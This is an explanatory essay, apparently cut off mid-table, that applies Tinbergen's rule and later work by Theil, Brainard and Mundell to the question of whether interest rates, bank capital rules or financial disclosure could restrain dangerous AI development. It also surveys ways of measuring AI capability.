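# Tinbergen's rule and the use of financial policy for AI safety goals

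## What Tinbergen's rule says and why it matters for AI

Tinbergen's rule is the principle in economic policy theory that a government needs at least as many independent policy tools as it has targets. A target is a measurable outcome for which policymakers have chosen a desired value, such as inflation of 2 percent. A policy tool is something a government body can set directly, such as an interest rate or a tax. The rule is named after Jan Tinbergen (1903–1994), the Dutch economist who worked it out in the early 1950s.

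Tinbergen's rule matters for AI because governments could, in principle, use financial policy to restrain the development of dangerous AI systems. Training the most capable models costs a great deal of money, and higher interest rates, stricter bank capital rules or fuller financial disclosure might make that money more expensive or harder to raise. But all three tools already have targets, and using them for AI safety as well adds a target without adding a tool. No published work appears to apply Tinbergen's rule by name to AI safety, so an analyst has to work out how it applies from economics, evidence on AI investment and the record of other industries.

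### Where the rule comes from

*Jan Tinbergen* (Cornelisse and van Dijk, 2006) traces Tinbergen's turn from physics to economics to the poverty he saw as a student in Leiden, when his mailman took him along on a round. In 1936 he published the first applied statistical model of a whole economy, 22 equations for the Netherlands. He concluded from it that the country should use one tool, devaluing the guilder, to reach one target, lower unemployment. By 1945, when he became the first director of the Dutch Central Planning Bureau, the government faced several problems at once. The war had run down the country's capital stock, inflation was pressing, employment was low and foreign exchange was extremely short. His work there led to two books, *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1952) and *Economic Policy: Principles and Design* (1956).

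Tinbergen's books contain little new economics. *The Old Theory of Economic Policy and the New Institutionalism* likens his approach to systems analysis in engineering, which seems right, because his subject was how to organize what economists already knew so that a government could use it to set policy. His main step was to treat a policy problem as an ordinary economic model with the known and unknown quantities swapped (Tinbergen, 1952, *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*). For example, a finance minister starts with a target for unemployment and solves for the tax rate, which a forecaster would take as known. The rule then follows from school algebra, since a set of equations with more equations than unknowns generally has no solution.

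The same problem arises in a house with one thermostat and two bedrooms, where one sleeper wants 17 degrees and the other wants 21. At least one of them will be uncomfortable at any setting, and a more accurate thermostat would not help. A second dial on the same boiler would not help either, because both dials would warm the two rooms in the same proportion. Tools are independent only if they affect the targets in different proportions. A plug-in heater in the second bedroom does this, because it warms that room more than the other. Some of its heat leaks through the wall, so the household has to turn the boiler down a little and adjust the two together, but it can now reach both temperatures.

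The leak matters because it shows that one tool can affect several targets at once, as most tools do. The rule is about whether some combination of settings reaches all the targets, though people often take it to mean that each tool should have one target to itself. Having fewer tools than targets can also work for a while. If both sleepers happened to want 19 degrees, one thermostat would be enough until one of them wanted a different temperature.

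Central banks face this problem. The US Federal Reserve has two goals, stable prices and maximum employment, and the St. Louis Fed's *How Does the Fed Interpret and Pursue the Dual Mandate?* explains that it pursues both mainly by moving one interest rate. When demand is weak, unemployment tends to rise and inflation to fall, and a rate cut helps with both. When an oil shock raises prices and unemployment together, no setting of the rate helps with both. The Fed eases the conflict by setting a numerical target for inflation, 2 percent, but none for employment, which is easier for a single tool to serve than two exact targets. The Federal Reserve's official explainer, *Monetary Policy*, says it sets no number for employment because forces outside monetary policy largely determine how much employment an economy can sustain.

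### Three financial tools and their present work

A policy rate is the short-term interest rate that a central bank sets. The Bank of England's *Interest rates and Bank Rate* (2026) describes the British one, Bank Rate, as the rate the Bank pays commercial banks on money they hold with it and charges them on loans. When it rises, those banks' customers usually pay more to borrow. The American rate works similarly, since a bank has little reason to lend for less than it can earn by leaving its money at the Fed. According to the Federal Reserve, changes in its rate also affect long-term loans, share prices and the exchange rate, and eventually business investment, because cheaper financing makes attractive some projects that firms had thought slightly unprofitable. The Federal Open Market Committee sets the US rate. Its legal goals are maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term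 interest rates, and the Fed expects the third to follow from the first two. In the UK, the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee meets eight times a year and aims at 2 percent inflation. The Governing Council of the European Central Bank sets rates for the euro area. The ECB (2025) also aims at 2 percent, over the medium term, and calls its policy rates its primary instrument. The European Parliament's *European Monetary Policy* (2025) gives price stability as the ECB's primary objective.

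A capital requirement is the share of a bank's risk-weighted assets that the bank must fund with its owners' money instead of borrowing. "Risk-weighted" means that a safe government bond counts for little or nothing, while an ordinary loan to a company may count in full. If the requirement is 10 percent, a bank that lends $100 million at full weight needs $10 million of shareholders' money behind the loan. If the borrower defaults, the shareholders take the first losses, which makes depositors safer. Governments created these rules to keep banks from failing, but higher requirements also tend to make lending more expensive, because shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do. Raising the risk weight on one class of loan tends to make that class in particular more expensive. The Basel Committee, a forum of central banks and supervisors, agrees on international minimum standards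 that have no legal force until its members adopt them. In the US, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation write the standards into rules. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, does most of this work. In the EU, the Parliament and the Council legislate, and the European Central Bank supervises the largest euro-area banks and can set additional requirements for each of them.

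Financial disclosure is the information that companies must give investors under securities law: audited accounts, a description of the main risks to the business, and prompt news of certain important events. The US Congress created the federal system in 1933 and 1934, after the stock market crash, so that people buying shares and bonds could judge what they were getting. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) writes the detailed rules. It does not decide whether a company is a good investment or whether its products are safe. The Financial Conduct Authority is the British counterpart. In the EU, the Parliament and the Council pass the main laws, national authorities enforce them, and the European Securities and Markets Authority coordinates. Disclosure changes a company's behavior only through other people. An investor who learns of a risk may sell, ask for a higher return or go to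 court, and managers who foresee this may act earlier.

### Capability risk and the money behind it

Capability risk is the risk of serious harm from what an AI system is able to do, either because someone misuses it or because of its own actions. As an example of misuse, *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a model that can discuss virology in detail, which might help someone make a bioweapon but might equally speed up work on a vaccine. Harm from a system's own actions has already happened on a small scale. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (Denton, 2025) describes a journalist whose AI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking for confirmation. The same failure could do serious harm in a far more capable system.

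Many other harms involve AI but are not capability risk in this sense. A crash in the shares of AI companies would hurt pension savers, and a wave of defaults on data center loans would hurt banks, but neither would immediately change what the models can do. Curl and Rozenshtein sort AI harms into six categories, including bias, surveillance and economic harm from automation, and insist that lawmakers decide which one they mean before choosing a remedy. That advice is especially important in finance, where "AI risk" usually means a danger to the financial system. For instance, the Center for American Progress' *Recommendations for Financial Regulatory Agencies To Take Further Action on AI* discusses bank capital because companies may soon let AI systems manage their cash, and many of these systems could empty the companies' accounts at the same time. More capital would help a bank survive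 those withdrawals, but it would not make a model less able to help design a pathogen.

Money affects capability risk by paying for hardware. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, need enormous amounts of training compute (the arithmetic operations that go into training a model). Those operations run on specialized chips in data centers. The hyperscalers (very large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet) can pay for much of this hardware from the cash flow of their older businesses, and can also borrow. Younger developers depend more on selling shares to investors and on renting data centers that other firms have built, often with debt.

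A financial tool reduces capability risk only if several steps all happen. The tool must make financing more expensive or scarcer for these particular companies, they must respond by buying less hardware, the shortage must delay or weaken their models, and that must make harm less likely. Any of these steps could fail. A company that finances its data centers from its own profits has little need for bank loans, and a developer short of chips may look for more efficient ways to train. How much a tool ultimately reduces risk is an empirical question, and the answer may differ among the three tools.

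### Too blunt, or better than nothing

Some argue that financial tools are the wrong ones for AI safety, partly because they are imprecise. Curl and Rozenshtein divide the AI industry into seven stages, from chip designers down to end users, and argue that interventions become blunter the further upstream they fall. Controls on the supply of chips cannot separate phishing emails from marketing copy, because the same model writes both. Lenders who finance the chips are even further upstream, and a rate rise that discourages building a data center also discourages a family from buying a house. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, a 2026 blog post, asks whether a proposed remedy targets the point "where the risk attaches" or just gives policymakers a powerful tool. The post is about broad AI regulation, but interest rates are much less targeted, since they are not specific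 to AI.

The other part of the argument is that existing tools are already being used for other goals. On 5 November 2026 the Bank of England raised Bank Rate by a quarter of a point to 4 percent. Conflict in the Middle East had driven up energy prices, inflation stood at 3.5 percent, and the Bank expected it to reach about 5 percent by mid-2027. Suppose that AI safety had required a rate of 6 percent on the same day. The Bank can set only one rate, so any move toward 6 percent would have taken it further from the rate it had chosen to control inflation. Even with enough tools, some danger would remain. The economist Robert Mundell (1962), in *The Appropriate Use of Monetary and Fiscal Policy*, studied a country with two independent tools and two goals, and concluded that pairing each tool with the wrong goal could leave the country worse off than before it acted. His goals were stability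 at home and balance in foreign payments, so the parallel is loose, but a central bank that lost control of inflation while trying to influence AI laboratories would be making a similar mistake.

Supporters of using financial policy for AI safety can accept nearly all of this and still argue that an imperfect tool available now is better than a precise one that does not yet exist. The precise tool would be a dedicated AI rule, meaning a legal rule written to govern AI models or their developers. A legislature would have to pass it, and then, as Curl and Rozenshtein point out, an agency would need the authority, expertise and budget to enforce it. Central banks and financial supervisors already have staff and legal powers, and a central bank can change its interest rate at its next meeting. In economists' terms, financial policy would be a "second best," the best policy available when the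 ideal one cannot be used, and it would only have to do more good than harm until a dedicated rule is in place.

Denton, who works on payments at the Bank of England and writes in a personal capacity, develops an argument of this type. AI agents that buy and sell things will mostly depend on existing payment networks. A few firms dominate those networks and can observe and block transactions, as they already do to enforce sanctions and money-laundering law. Regulators could therefore cap what an agent may spend, require its wallet to be registered or cut it off altogether, and could relax the controls later if the fears proved exaggerated. The Center for American Progress also urges American financial agencies to use their existing powers immediately. Neither, however, proposes using interest rates or bank capital to slow AI development. Denton's controls apply to the AI agent itself, which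 makes them much closer to a dedicated AI rule than to a change in Bank Rate, and the Center is concerned with the safety of banks and their customers. Their reasoning about speed and existing powers also applies to interest rates and bank capital rules, but those tools lack the precision of Denton's controls.

The phrase "does not yet exist" also needs qualifying. By Curl and Rozenshtein's count, US states enacted almost 150 AI bills in 2025 alone, on subjects as varied as deepfakes and biased decision systems. The dispute is over whether existing law addresses capability risk strongly enough.

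Tinbergen's rule alone doesn't show which of the two positions is right, because it concerns the number of policy tools and the positions differ mostly over magnitudes. If taxes or public spending could do part of the work of controlling inflation, a government might be able to use the policy rate partly for AI goals without breaking the rule. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on the effect size, which is how much one unit of a policy tool changes a target, and on the side effects, which are the tool's effects on everything else. A blunt tool might be worth using despite its side effects if it had a large effect on capability risk, but not if that effect were close to zero.

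### Who faces the decision, and the steps of the analysis

In the 1959 essay *Problems of planning economic policy*, Tinbergen (1998) called it a useful fiction to treat a central government as a single policymaker. The fiction is less useful for AI and finance, because different people control different tools. A legislator can change a central bank's goals or add a tool by passing a dedicated AI rule. A central banker can do neither, and has to justify each rate decision by the goals already in the law. A financial supervisor at the SEC or the Prudential Regulation Authority has some discretion over disclosure or capital, within statutes about investors and banks. Advisers to these officials decide nothing themselves, and Tinbergen limited the scientist's part to "making a first suggestion" for others to criticize.

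He also gave the order of work: settle the aims, set them against the available means, and find out how strongly each of the means acts on each aim. He expected "a good deal of intuitive simplification or guesswork" along the way, even in ordinary economic policy. For the present question the steps are these:

1. State the targets as outcomes that someone can measure. "Inflation of 2 percent" qualifies, and "safe AI" does not yet.
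2. List the policy tools and test whether they are independent enough to reach the targets together.
3. Estimate what each tool does to each target, including its side effects. For capability risk this takes an extra estimate that inflation doesn't require, namely how far a cut in spending slows the growth of capability.
4. Compare the financial tools with dedicated AI rules, on the same targets.
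5. Decide what to do while such rules are missing or weak, and under what conditions to stop doing it.

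## Listing targets and tools and testing whether they can work together

"AI safety" cannot be a target, because it covers several outcomes, and some can improve while others get worse. For capability risk, four outcomes matter most: how fast AI capabilities grow, whether a developer releases a dangerous model, how well the developer protects the model's weights, and how well safety research keeps up. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Much safety research concerns alignment, which means getting AI systems to behave as people intend.

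A recent decision at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows that these outcomes can change separately. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which slows capability growth at one company. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Anthropic wanted the time to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of its models, and it moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier model development to safety work. Customers kept their access to the existing models.

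Anthropic was well funded when it slowed down. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, notes that the company had joined the stock market eleven days earlier, after raising $81 billion in the largest share offering on record. A developer that slowed down because it had run out of money might instead cut its security team before its training budget, or release a model early because it needed the revenue. Higher financing costs might therefore slow capability growth but make the other three outcomes worse.

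Each outcome also needs a measure and a desired value before it counts as a target. For releases, a government could count the models that developers release after failing a danger test, and aim for zero. For security, it could hire a team of attackers and see whether they can copy the weights. Safety research is harder to measure, since the number of people doing it reflects effort but is a poor measure of results. Capability growth is also hard to measure, and growth in AI compute (the computing power that developers use) is only a rough stand-in for it.

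A target for capability growth must also specify whose capabilities it covers. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If one company stops for six weeks, its rivals may pass it, and the world's most capable model may arrive on almost the same date as it would have without the pause.

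Adding these four targets to the three that the financial tools already have (stable prices, sound banks and informed investors) makes seven targets for three tools. This count leaves out employment, which is also an existing goal. However, "a dedicated AI rule" may be several tools. Ortutay lists what Amodei wants from legislators: risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a power to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. A legislature that passed both blocks would gain two tools, because a block on training acts mainly on the pace of capability growth, while a block on deployment acts on releases.

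### The algebra behind the count

The relation between tools and targets fits in one line:

y = Ax + b

Here y is the list of target outcomes, x is the list of tool settings, and b is the list of outcomes that would follow if nobody changed any tool setting. A is a table of effect sizes, with a row for each target and a column for each tool. The Dutch economist Henri Theil used the same equation with other letters in *Forecasting in Its Relation to Government Policy-Making* (1960). A policymaker who wants the outcomes y* has to find settings x that make Ax equal to y* − b, the difference between the desired outcomes and those expected without any change.

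A graph with inflation on one axis and the growth of AI compute on the other shows why the number of tools matters. Changing the policy rate moves the economy along a straight line through the point b, so a policymaker using only the rate can reach only the points on that line. With a second tool that moves the economy in a different direction, the policymaker can combine the two movements to reach any point on the graph. A third target adds a third dimension, and with two tools the policymaker can reach only the points on a plane within that space.

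In *How econometric models help policy makers*, Don (2004) calls the requirement to have at least as many tools as targets the order condition, and adds that it is necessary but not sufficient. The tools must also satisfy a rank condition, which Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and Hughes Hallett (2011), in *The theory of economic policy*, state as linear independence. This means that a policymaker must not be able to reproduce the effects of one tool by combining the others. Two dials on the same boiler fail this test because they move the targets in the same proportions.

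Most discussion of the rule concerns A, but errors in b can do as much damage. Theil compared Dutch government forecasts for 1949 to 1955 (excluding 1952) with actual outcomes and found that the predicted changes were on average only about 70 percent as large as the real ones. The economists Lips and Schouten then put the true values of outside factors, such as import prices, into the forecasting model. The forecasts improved substantially and most of the bias disappeared. Theil concluded that most of the error had come from bad predictions of those outside factors, which means that b was wrong.

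For AI, b is changing quickly. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. A policymaker who foresaw only 70 percent of a change like that would set every tool too low, even if they knew exactly what each tool does.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a government wants to lower inflation by 1 percentage point and the annual growth of AI compute by 20 points. It is considering three tools. All the effect sizes in this table are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

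| Tool | Lowers inflation by | Lowers compute growth by | Compute effect divided by inflation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point on the policy rate | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| One unit of a dedicated AI rule | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| One unit of a bank capital rule | 0.25 | 1.1 | 4.4 |

Start with the policy rate and the AI rule. If r is the rise in the rate and a is the number of units of the AI rule, the government needs:

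0.5r + 0.1a = 1 (inflation)

2r + 10a = 20 (compute growth)

The solution is to raise the rate by about 1.67 points and apply about 1.67 units of the AI rule. If the central bank first raises the rate by 2 points, it meets the inflation target and lowers compute growth by 4 points, which leaves 16 points to cut. Each unit of the AI rule then lowers compute growth by 10 points, but it also lowers inflation by 0.1 points more than the government wanted. The central bank can correct this by taking 0.2 points off the rate, which raises compute growth by 0.4 points. Each unit therefore lowers compute growth by a net 9.6 points, and 16 divided by 9.6 is about 1.67. The corrections also reduce the rate increase from 2 points to about 1.67.

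If the central bank used only the policy rate, it would have to raise it by 10 points to meet the compute target, and inflation would fall by 5 points instead of the 1 point the government wanted. In a country where inflation started at 3 percent, prices would then fall by 2 percent a year. Raising the rate by 2 points would meet the inflation target exactly but get only a fifth of the way to the compute target.

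Now suppose that the legislature has passed no AI rule, and the government tries to use the bank capital rule in its place. With c for the number of units of the capital rule, the equations become:

0.5r + 0.25c = 1

2r + 1.1c = 20

There are still two tools and two targets, and the tools are strictly independent because their ratios of effect on compute growth to effect on inflation differ (4 and 4.4). But hitting both targets would take a rate cut of 78 points and 160 units of the capital rule, which no central bank could do. One unit of the capital rule lowers compute growth by 1.1 points and inflation by 0.25. To bring inflation back up, the central bank has to cut the rate by half a point, which raises compute growth by 1 point. Each unit therefore lowers compute growth by only 0.1 points on net, so covering the remaining 16 points takes 160 units.

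The same arithmetic applies even if nobody is trying to solve the equations. If a bank supervisor tightened the capital rule by 10 units to slow AI, compute growth would at first fall by 11 points and inflation by 2.5. A central bank doing its job would respond to the lower inflation by cutting the rate by 5 points, which would raise compute growth by 10 points. The large tightening of bank rules would then have reduced compute growth by only 1 point.

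Such a plan would also be very sensitive to errors in the estimates. If the capital rule's true effect on inflation were 5 percent smaller than estimated (0.2375 instead of 0.25), the planned settings would raise inflation by 1 point instead of lowering it by 1. In the earlier plan, a 5 percent error in the AI rule's effect on inflation would change the result by less than a hundredth of a point. So besides counting tools, an analyst has to ask how different their effects are and whether anyone could estimate the difference accurately enough to rely on it.

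Economists know this problem from ordinary policy. James Tobin's *On the theory of macroeconomic policy* (1990) examines the two standard tools for managing demand, interest rates and government budgets, and the two usual goals, full employment and stable prices. It concludes that the tools are collinear with respect to those goals, meaning that they push in the same direction, apart from small and temporary effects through exchange rates. A government with both tools therefore still cannot reach both goals.

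Tobin also found that the mix of monetary and budget policy affects how a country divides its output between investment and consumption. A government could raise interest rates and cut taxes at the same time, so that investment fell while total demand and inflation stayed about the same. Data centers are investment, so in principle a government could restrain AI spending this way without giving up control of inflation. But houses, factories and power stations are investment too, so the mix would reduce total investment and do little to increase AI's share of the reduction.

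### Accepting partial success

So far the targets have been exact numbers that a policy either hits or misses. Don explains that Tinbergen adopted fixed targets as a shortcut. In theory, a government should maximize a welfare function, which ranks every possible combination of outcomes, but Tinbergen doubted that policymakers could write theirs down. The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch was more hopeful and interviewed leading policymakers to find out their welfare functions.

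Theil went further and replaced the fixed targets with a quadratic function of the outcomes. In its simplest form, this function is a loss, calculated by squaring the distance between each outcome and its desired value, multiplying each square by a weight that reflects the outcome's importance, and adding up the results. The best policy is the one with the smallest loss. Such a policy exists even when there are too few tools to hit every target, so the policymaker can still aim for partial success.

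In the invented example, suppose that the policy rate is the only tool, and that the government considers missing the compute target by 20 points as bad as missing the inflation target by 1. The loss is then:

(0.5r − 1)² + (2r − 20)²/400

The total loss is smallest when the rate rises by about 2.3 points, compared with 2 points for inflation alone. Compute growth then falls by 4.6 points instead of 4, inflation falls slightly too far, and the total loss is about 4 percent lower than if the central bank had ignored AI. If the government cared more about compute, and considered missing that target by 10 points as bad as missing the inflation target by 1 point, the best rise would be 3.1 points.

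This undermines the argument for leaving out financial tools simply because there are too few of them. When the rate is exactly right for inflation, a small move away from it adds almost nothing to the inflation part of the loss, because that part grows with the square of the miss. In the example, raising the rate from 2 points to 2.1 adds 0.0025 to the inflation part and takes about 0.016 off the compute part. As long as the rate has some effect on an AI target that the government cares about, a small tilt toward that target reduces the loss.

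But this conclusion assumes that the rate started at the best setting for everything else as well. If the extra tenth of a point also pushed some families out of their homes, that harm might outweigh a very small gain on AI. Theil's function can include the tool settings, so an analyst can penalize any use of a tool. The weight on AI is also a political choice. A central banker whose statute contains no AI goal has no authority to give AI its own weight, and without that weight the best rise is again 2 points. A dedicated AI rule would also remove the reason for the tilt, because with both tools the government could reach both targets exactly, at a rate below the one it would choose for inflation alone.

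Another weakness of the squared loss is that it treats a miss in either direction as equally bad. Don doubts that this holds even in ordinary economic policy, where setbacks cause governments more trouble than windfalls. It seems even less likely to hold for capability risk, because slowing AI too much would delay useful products and research, while slowing it too little could permit a catastrophe. Someone who takes that difference seriously would put more weight on the AI target than the example does and accept worse results elsewhere to reach it.

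### When nobody knows how strong a tool is

Theil's chapter treats b as uncertain and the effect sizes in A as known. In that case, with a quadratic loss, he advises using the best forecast of b and acting as if it were certain, which economists call certainty equivalence. This approach suits financial tools for AI poorly because the largest uncertainty is about what the tools would do.

William Brainard, in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967), worked out how uncertain effect sizes change the best policy. Take one tool and one target, so that y = ax, and let T be the desired value of y. The policymaker doesn't know a, but knows its average, ā, and its standard deviation, σ, which measures how far the true value typically lies from the average. The expected squared miss is then:

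(āx − T)² + σ²x²

The expression (āx − T)² is the miss on average, and a policymaker could make it zero by choosing x = T/ā. The expression σ²x² is the spread of possible results around the average, and it grows with the dose. A larger dose of a tool with unknown strength makes the outcome less predictable. Balancing the two gives the best dose:

x = āT/(ā² + σ²)

If σ is zero, this is the full dose, T/ā. If σ equals ā, it is half the full dose, and if σ is three times ā, a tenth.

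Suppose the policymaker has only the compute target of 20 points, ignoring inflation. Each one-point rise in the policy rate has an average effect of 2 points, so a policymaker who ignored uncertainty would raise the rate by 10 points, a very large increase. If σ is also 2, this rise would hit the target on average, but its results would vary so much that the expected squared miss would be 400, the same as from doing nothing. A 5-point rise would reduce the expected squared miss to 200.

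Brainard's formula matters most for tools that are both weak and uncertain. If σ stays at 2 but the average effect is only 0.2, a policymaker who treated that average as certain would need a rise of 100 points. The formula gives a rise of about 1 point, with an expected effect on compute growth of 0.2 points. Such a small effect doesn't quite justify leaving the tool out, because the best dose is zero only when the average effect is zero, but the formula does rule out making up for a tool's weakness by using more of it. If the evidence can't show that a financial tool's average effect on capability risk is above zero, there is very little reason to use it for that purpose.

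Central bankers still use this reasoning. BasisPoint Insight's *Hasn’t Central Banking Moved Beyond Brainard?* (2026) describes how Sanjay Malhotra, the governor of the Reserve Bank of India, invoked Brainard's principle to defend caution during an energy shock. But *Monetary policy and uncertainty* (Batini, Martin and Salmon, 1999) points out that Brainard himself noted the principle can fail when several uncertain quantities vary together. The paper adds that doubts about whether the whole model of the economy is right can call for a stronger response.

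The Banque de France describes another exception. If businesses know that a central bank will respond weakly to inflation, they expect more of it and raise their prices. The central bank may then end up raising rates as much as it would have without the caution, with inflation further from its target. The same article cites research that ranked policies by their worst outcomes and found aggressive policy the least bad. People who worry mainly about the worst case in AI might therefore reject a cautious use of financial policy. To be consistent, they would have to believe that the policy still works in that case, which is a strong assumption when AI companies are growing rapidly and investors are eager to fund them.

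The uncertainty may also last. Acocella and colleagues recount Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism that people change their behavior when they understand a policy, so effect sizes estimated under an old policy may not hold under a new one. Past data on interest rates and investment come from years when no central bank was trying to slow AI. A developer that learned of such a plan could borrow early at a fixed rate, which would reduce the effect of later rate increases.

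### Spreading the work over several tools

When policymakers know what effect each tool will have, one tool is enough for one target. Brainard found that when the effects are uncertain, the best policy generally uses every available tool, even for a single target. Tobin compares the policymaker to an investor who holds many shares because any one of them may fail.

If two tools each have an average effect of ā and a standard deviation of ā, and their errors are unrelated, the best policy uses each at a third of the full dose. The expected squared miss is then a third of T², compared with half of T² for one tool. The improvement comes from the chance that one tool works better than expected when the other works worse.

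If the tools differ, each one's expected contribution is proportional to (ā/σ)², where ā is its average effect and σ is the standard deviation of that effect. Suppose an AI rule's average effect is twice its standard deviation, while for the policy rate the two are equal. The AI rule should then contribute four times as much as the rate, which still has a minor role even though the AI rule is clearly better.

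This is the best theoretical argument for including financial tools, and supporters could still make it after a dedicated AI rule was in force. A legislature might write the rule badly, or developers might find ways around it, but there would still be some restraint on their financing. This gain depends on the tools' errors being unrelated. The policy rate and a bank capital rule both work by making finance more expensive, so both would fail if developers paid for their data centers from profits, and using two would be little better than using one. The argument therefore favors combining a financial tool with an AI rule much more than combining two financial tools.

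Brainard's result for a single target also ignores each tool's effects on other targets. An investor can usually buy another stock without causing inflation or unemployment, but a policy tool can have such side effects. Once the analyst includes them in the loss function, the best weight to give a blunt tool may shrink to almost nothing.

### Which tool should aim at which target

Solving all the equations at once requires someone who controls all the tools. In practice, a central bank, a bank supervisor and an AI regulator would each adjust its own tool according to its own target. Mundell pointed out that Tinbergen's rule shows whether a solution exists and where it lies, but not whether policymakers acting separately will reach it. He proposed pairing each tool with the target on which it has the greatest relative effect.

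His own example was a country with full employment and a deficit in its foreign payments. If the government tightens its budget to cure the deficit, spending falls and unemployment threatens to rise, so the central bank cuts interest rates. Lower rates send capital abroad, and the deficit becomes larger than it was at the start. The government tightens the budget again, and each round takes the country further from balance. If the central bank instead uses interest rates to correct foreign payments and the government uses the budget to maintain employment, each round brings the country closer to balance. Interest rates are better suited to foreign payments because higher rates attract capital from abroad as well as restraining spending at home, so their effect on payments is relatively large.

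The same thing happens with the invented numbers. The central bank uses the policy rate to control inflation, and the AI regulator uses its rule to control compute growth. The central bank raises the rate by 2 points, and the regulator, seeing compute growth fall by 4, adds 1.6 units of its rule. Inflation is now slightly too low, so the central bank cuts its increase to 1.68 points, and the regulator moves to about 1.66 units. After two rounds, both are very close to the solution, although neither has considered the other's target.

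With the assignments swapped, the central bank raises the rate by 10 points to meet the compute target. Inflation falls by 5 points, and the AI regulator, now responsible for inflation, loosens its rule by 40 units to correct this. That raises compute growth by 400 points, and the central bank responds by increasing its total rate rise to 210 points. The policymakers have enough independent tools, and they could meet both targets by raising the rate by 1.67 points and tightening the rule by 1.67 units, but each step moves them further from that solution.

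Of the three amendments, Mundell's gives the most support to keeping the policy rate out of AI policy. It compares tools by the ratio of their effect on AI to their effect on inflation. It would therefore still assign the rate to inflation even if a one-point increase slowed AI quite strongly, provided that the AI rule had a larger ratio. A rule that applies directly to AI models will almost certainly meet that condition. The principle is also practical, because applying it requires knowing only which tool has the larger ratio, not accurate effect sizes.

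However, the support depends on there being an AI rule. Without one, the policy rate should still be assigned to inflation, and the bank capital rule is the best remaining tool for the compute target in the example, because its ratio of 4.4 is slightly above the policy rate's 4. This pairing is stable, but each round closes only an eleventh of the remaining distance to the solution. After eight rounds, the two authorities would be about halfway to a rate cut of 78 points.

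## Measuring capability and estimating how far less spending slows it

In the invented examples above, the target was the growth of AI compute, but compute matters for safety only because of what developers do with it. Financial tools such as higher interest rates and stricter bank rules differ in how much they cut spending, but the later links, from spending to compute, capability and risk, are the same for all of them. Suppose that the leading developers have 10 percent less compute than they would otherwise have had. Estimating how much later they would reach a dangerous level of capability requires a way to measure capability and a theory of how it depends on compute.

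### Four measures of capability

Training compute is the simplest measure, since a developer can calculate it before training begins, and some AI laws use it to decide which models they cover. But it has become a weak guide to what a model can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that this count includes the later stages of training. Because Kaplan said only "most", the largest models may have used more.

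Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. Developers measure it after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning (RL), in which they reward the model for good results such as working code. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's losses going back to GPT-3.5. He proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss, and promise not to cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he favors loss because it sums up many abilities in one number, doesn't hit a ceiling as most tests do, and may give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) notes that each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders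 can compare the slopes of two companies' loss curves but not their levels.

A combined benchmark index merges the results of many tests. Single tests soon stop being useful because the best models score close to 100 percent, and two models may never have taken the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with both problems by giving every model a capability C and every test a difficulty D on the same scale. The expected score is then:

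score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent, and α sets how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 percent. Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They found that the capability of the best models had risen by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A single number can't capture all of a model's strengths and weaknesses, however. Some Claude models scored higher than the equation predicts on a coding test and lower on one that involves images.

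Anthropic runs its own version of this index. Its best released model, Fable 5.2, scores 179.4, and an unreleased model from November 2026 scores 186.3, according to 机器之心. A government that tested only public models would therefore learn late how capable the most advanced models are.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by a model's "time horizon," the length of software task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* puts the more recent pace at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. In the data of Ho and colleagues, the index explains 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, so the two measures largely agree.

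Time horizons are easy to understand but may overstate what models can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the estimated task lengths are 33 times what OpenAI finds in its own work and 41 times what Google finds. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) warn that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

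The four measures can only indicate how soon models might be able to help make a pathogen or escape their developers' control. None of them directly shows whether a model has these abilities.

### Equal loss, unequal capability

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's loss curve in reply, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it doesn't capture what a model learns in RL. This table shows loss alongside the score on Anthropic's capability index.

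| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
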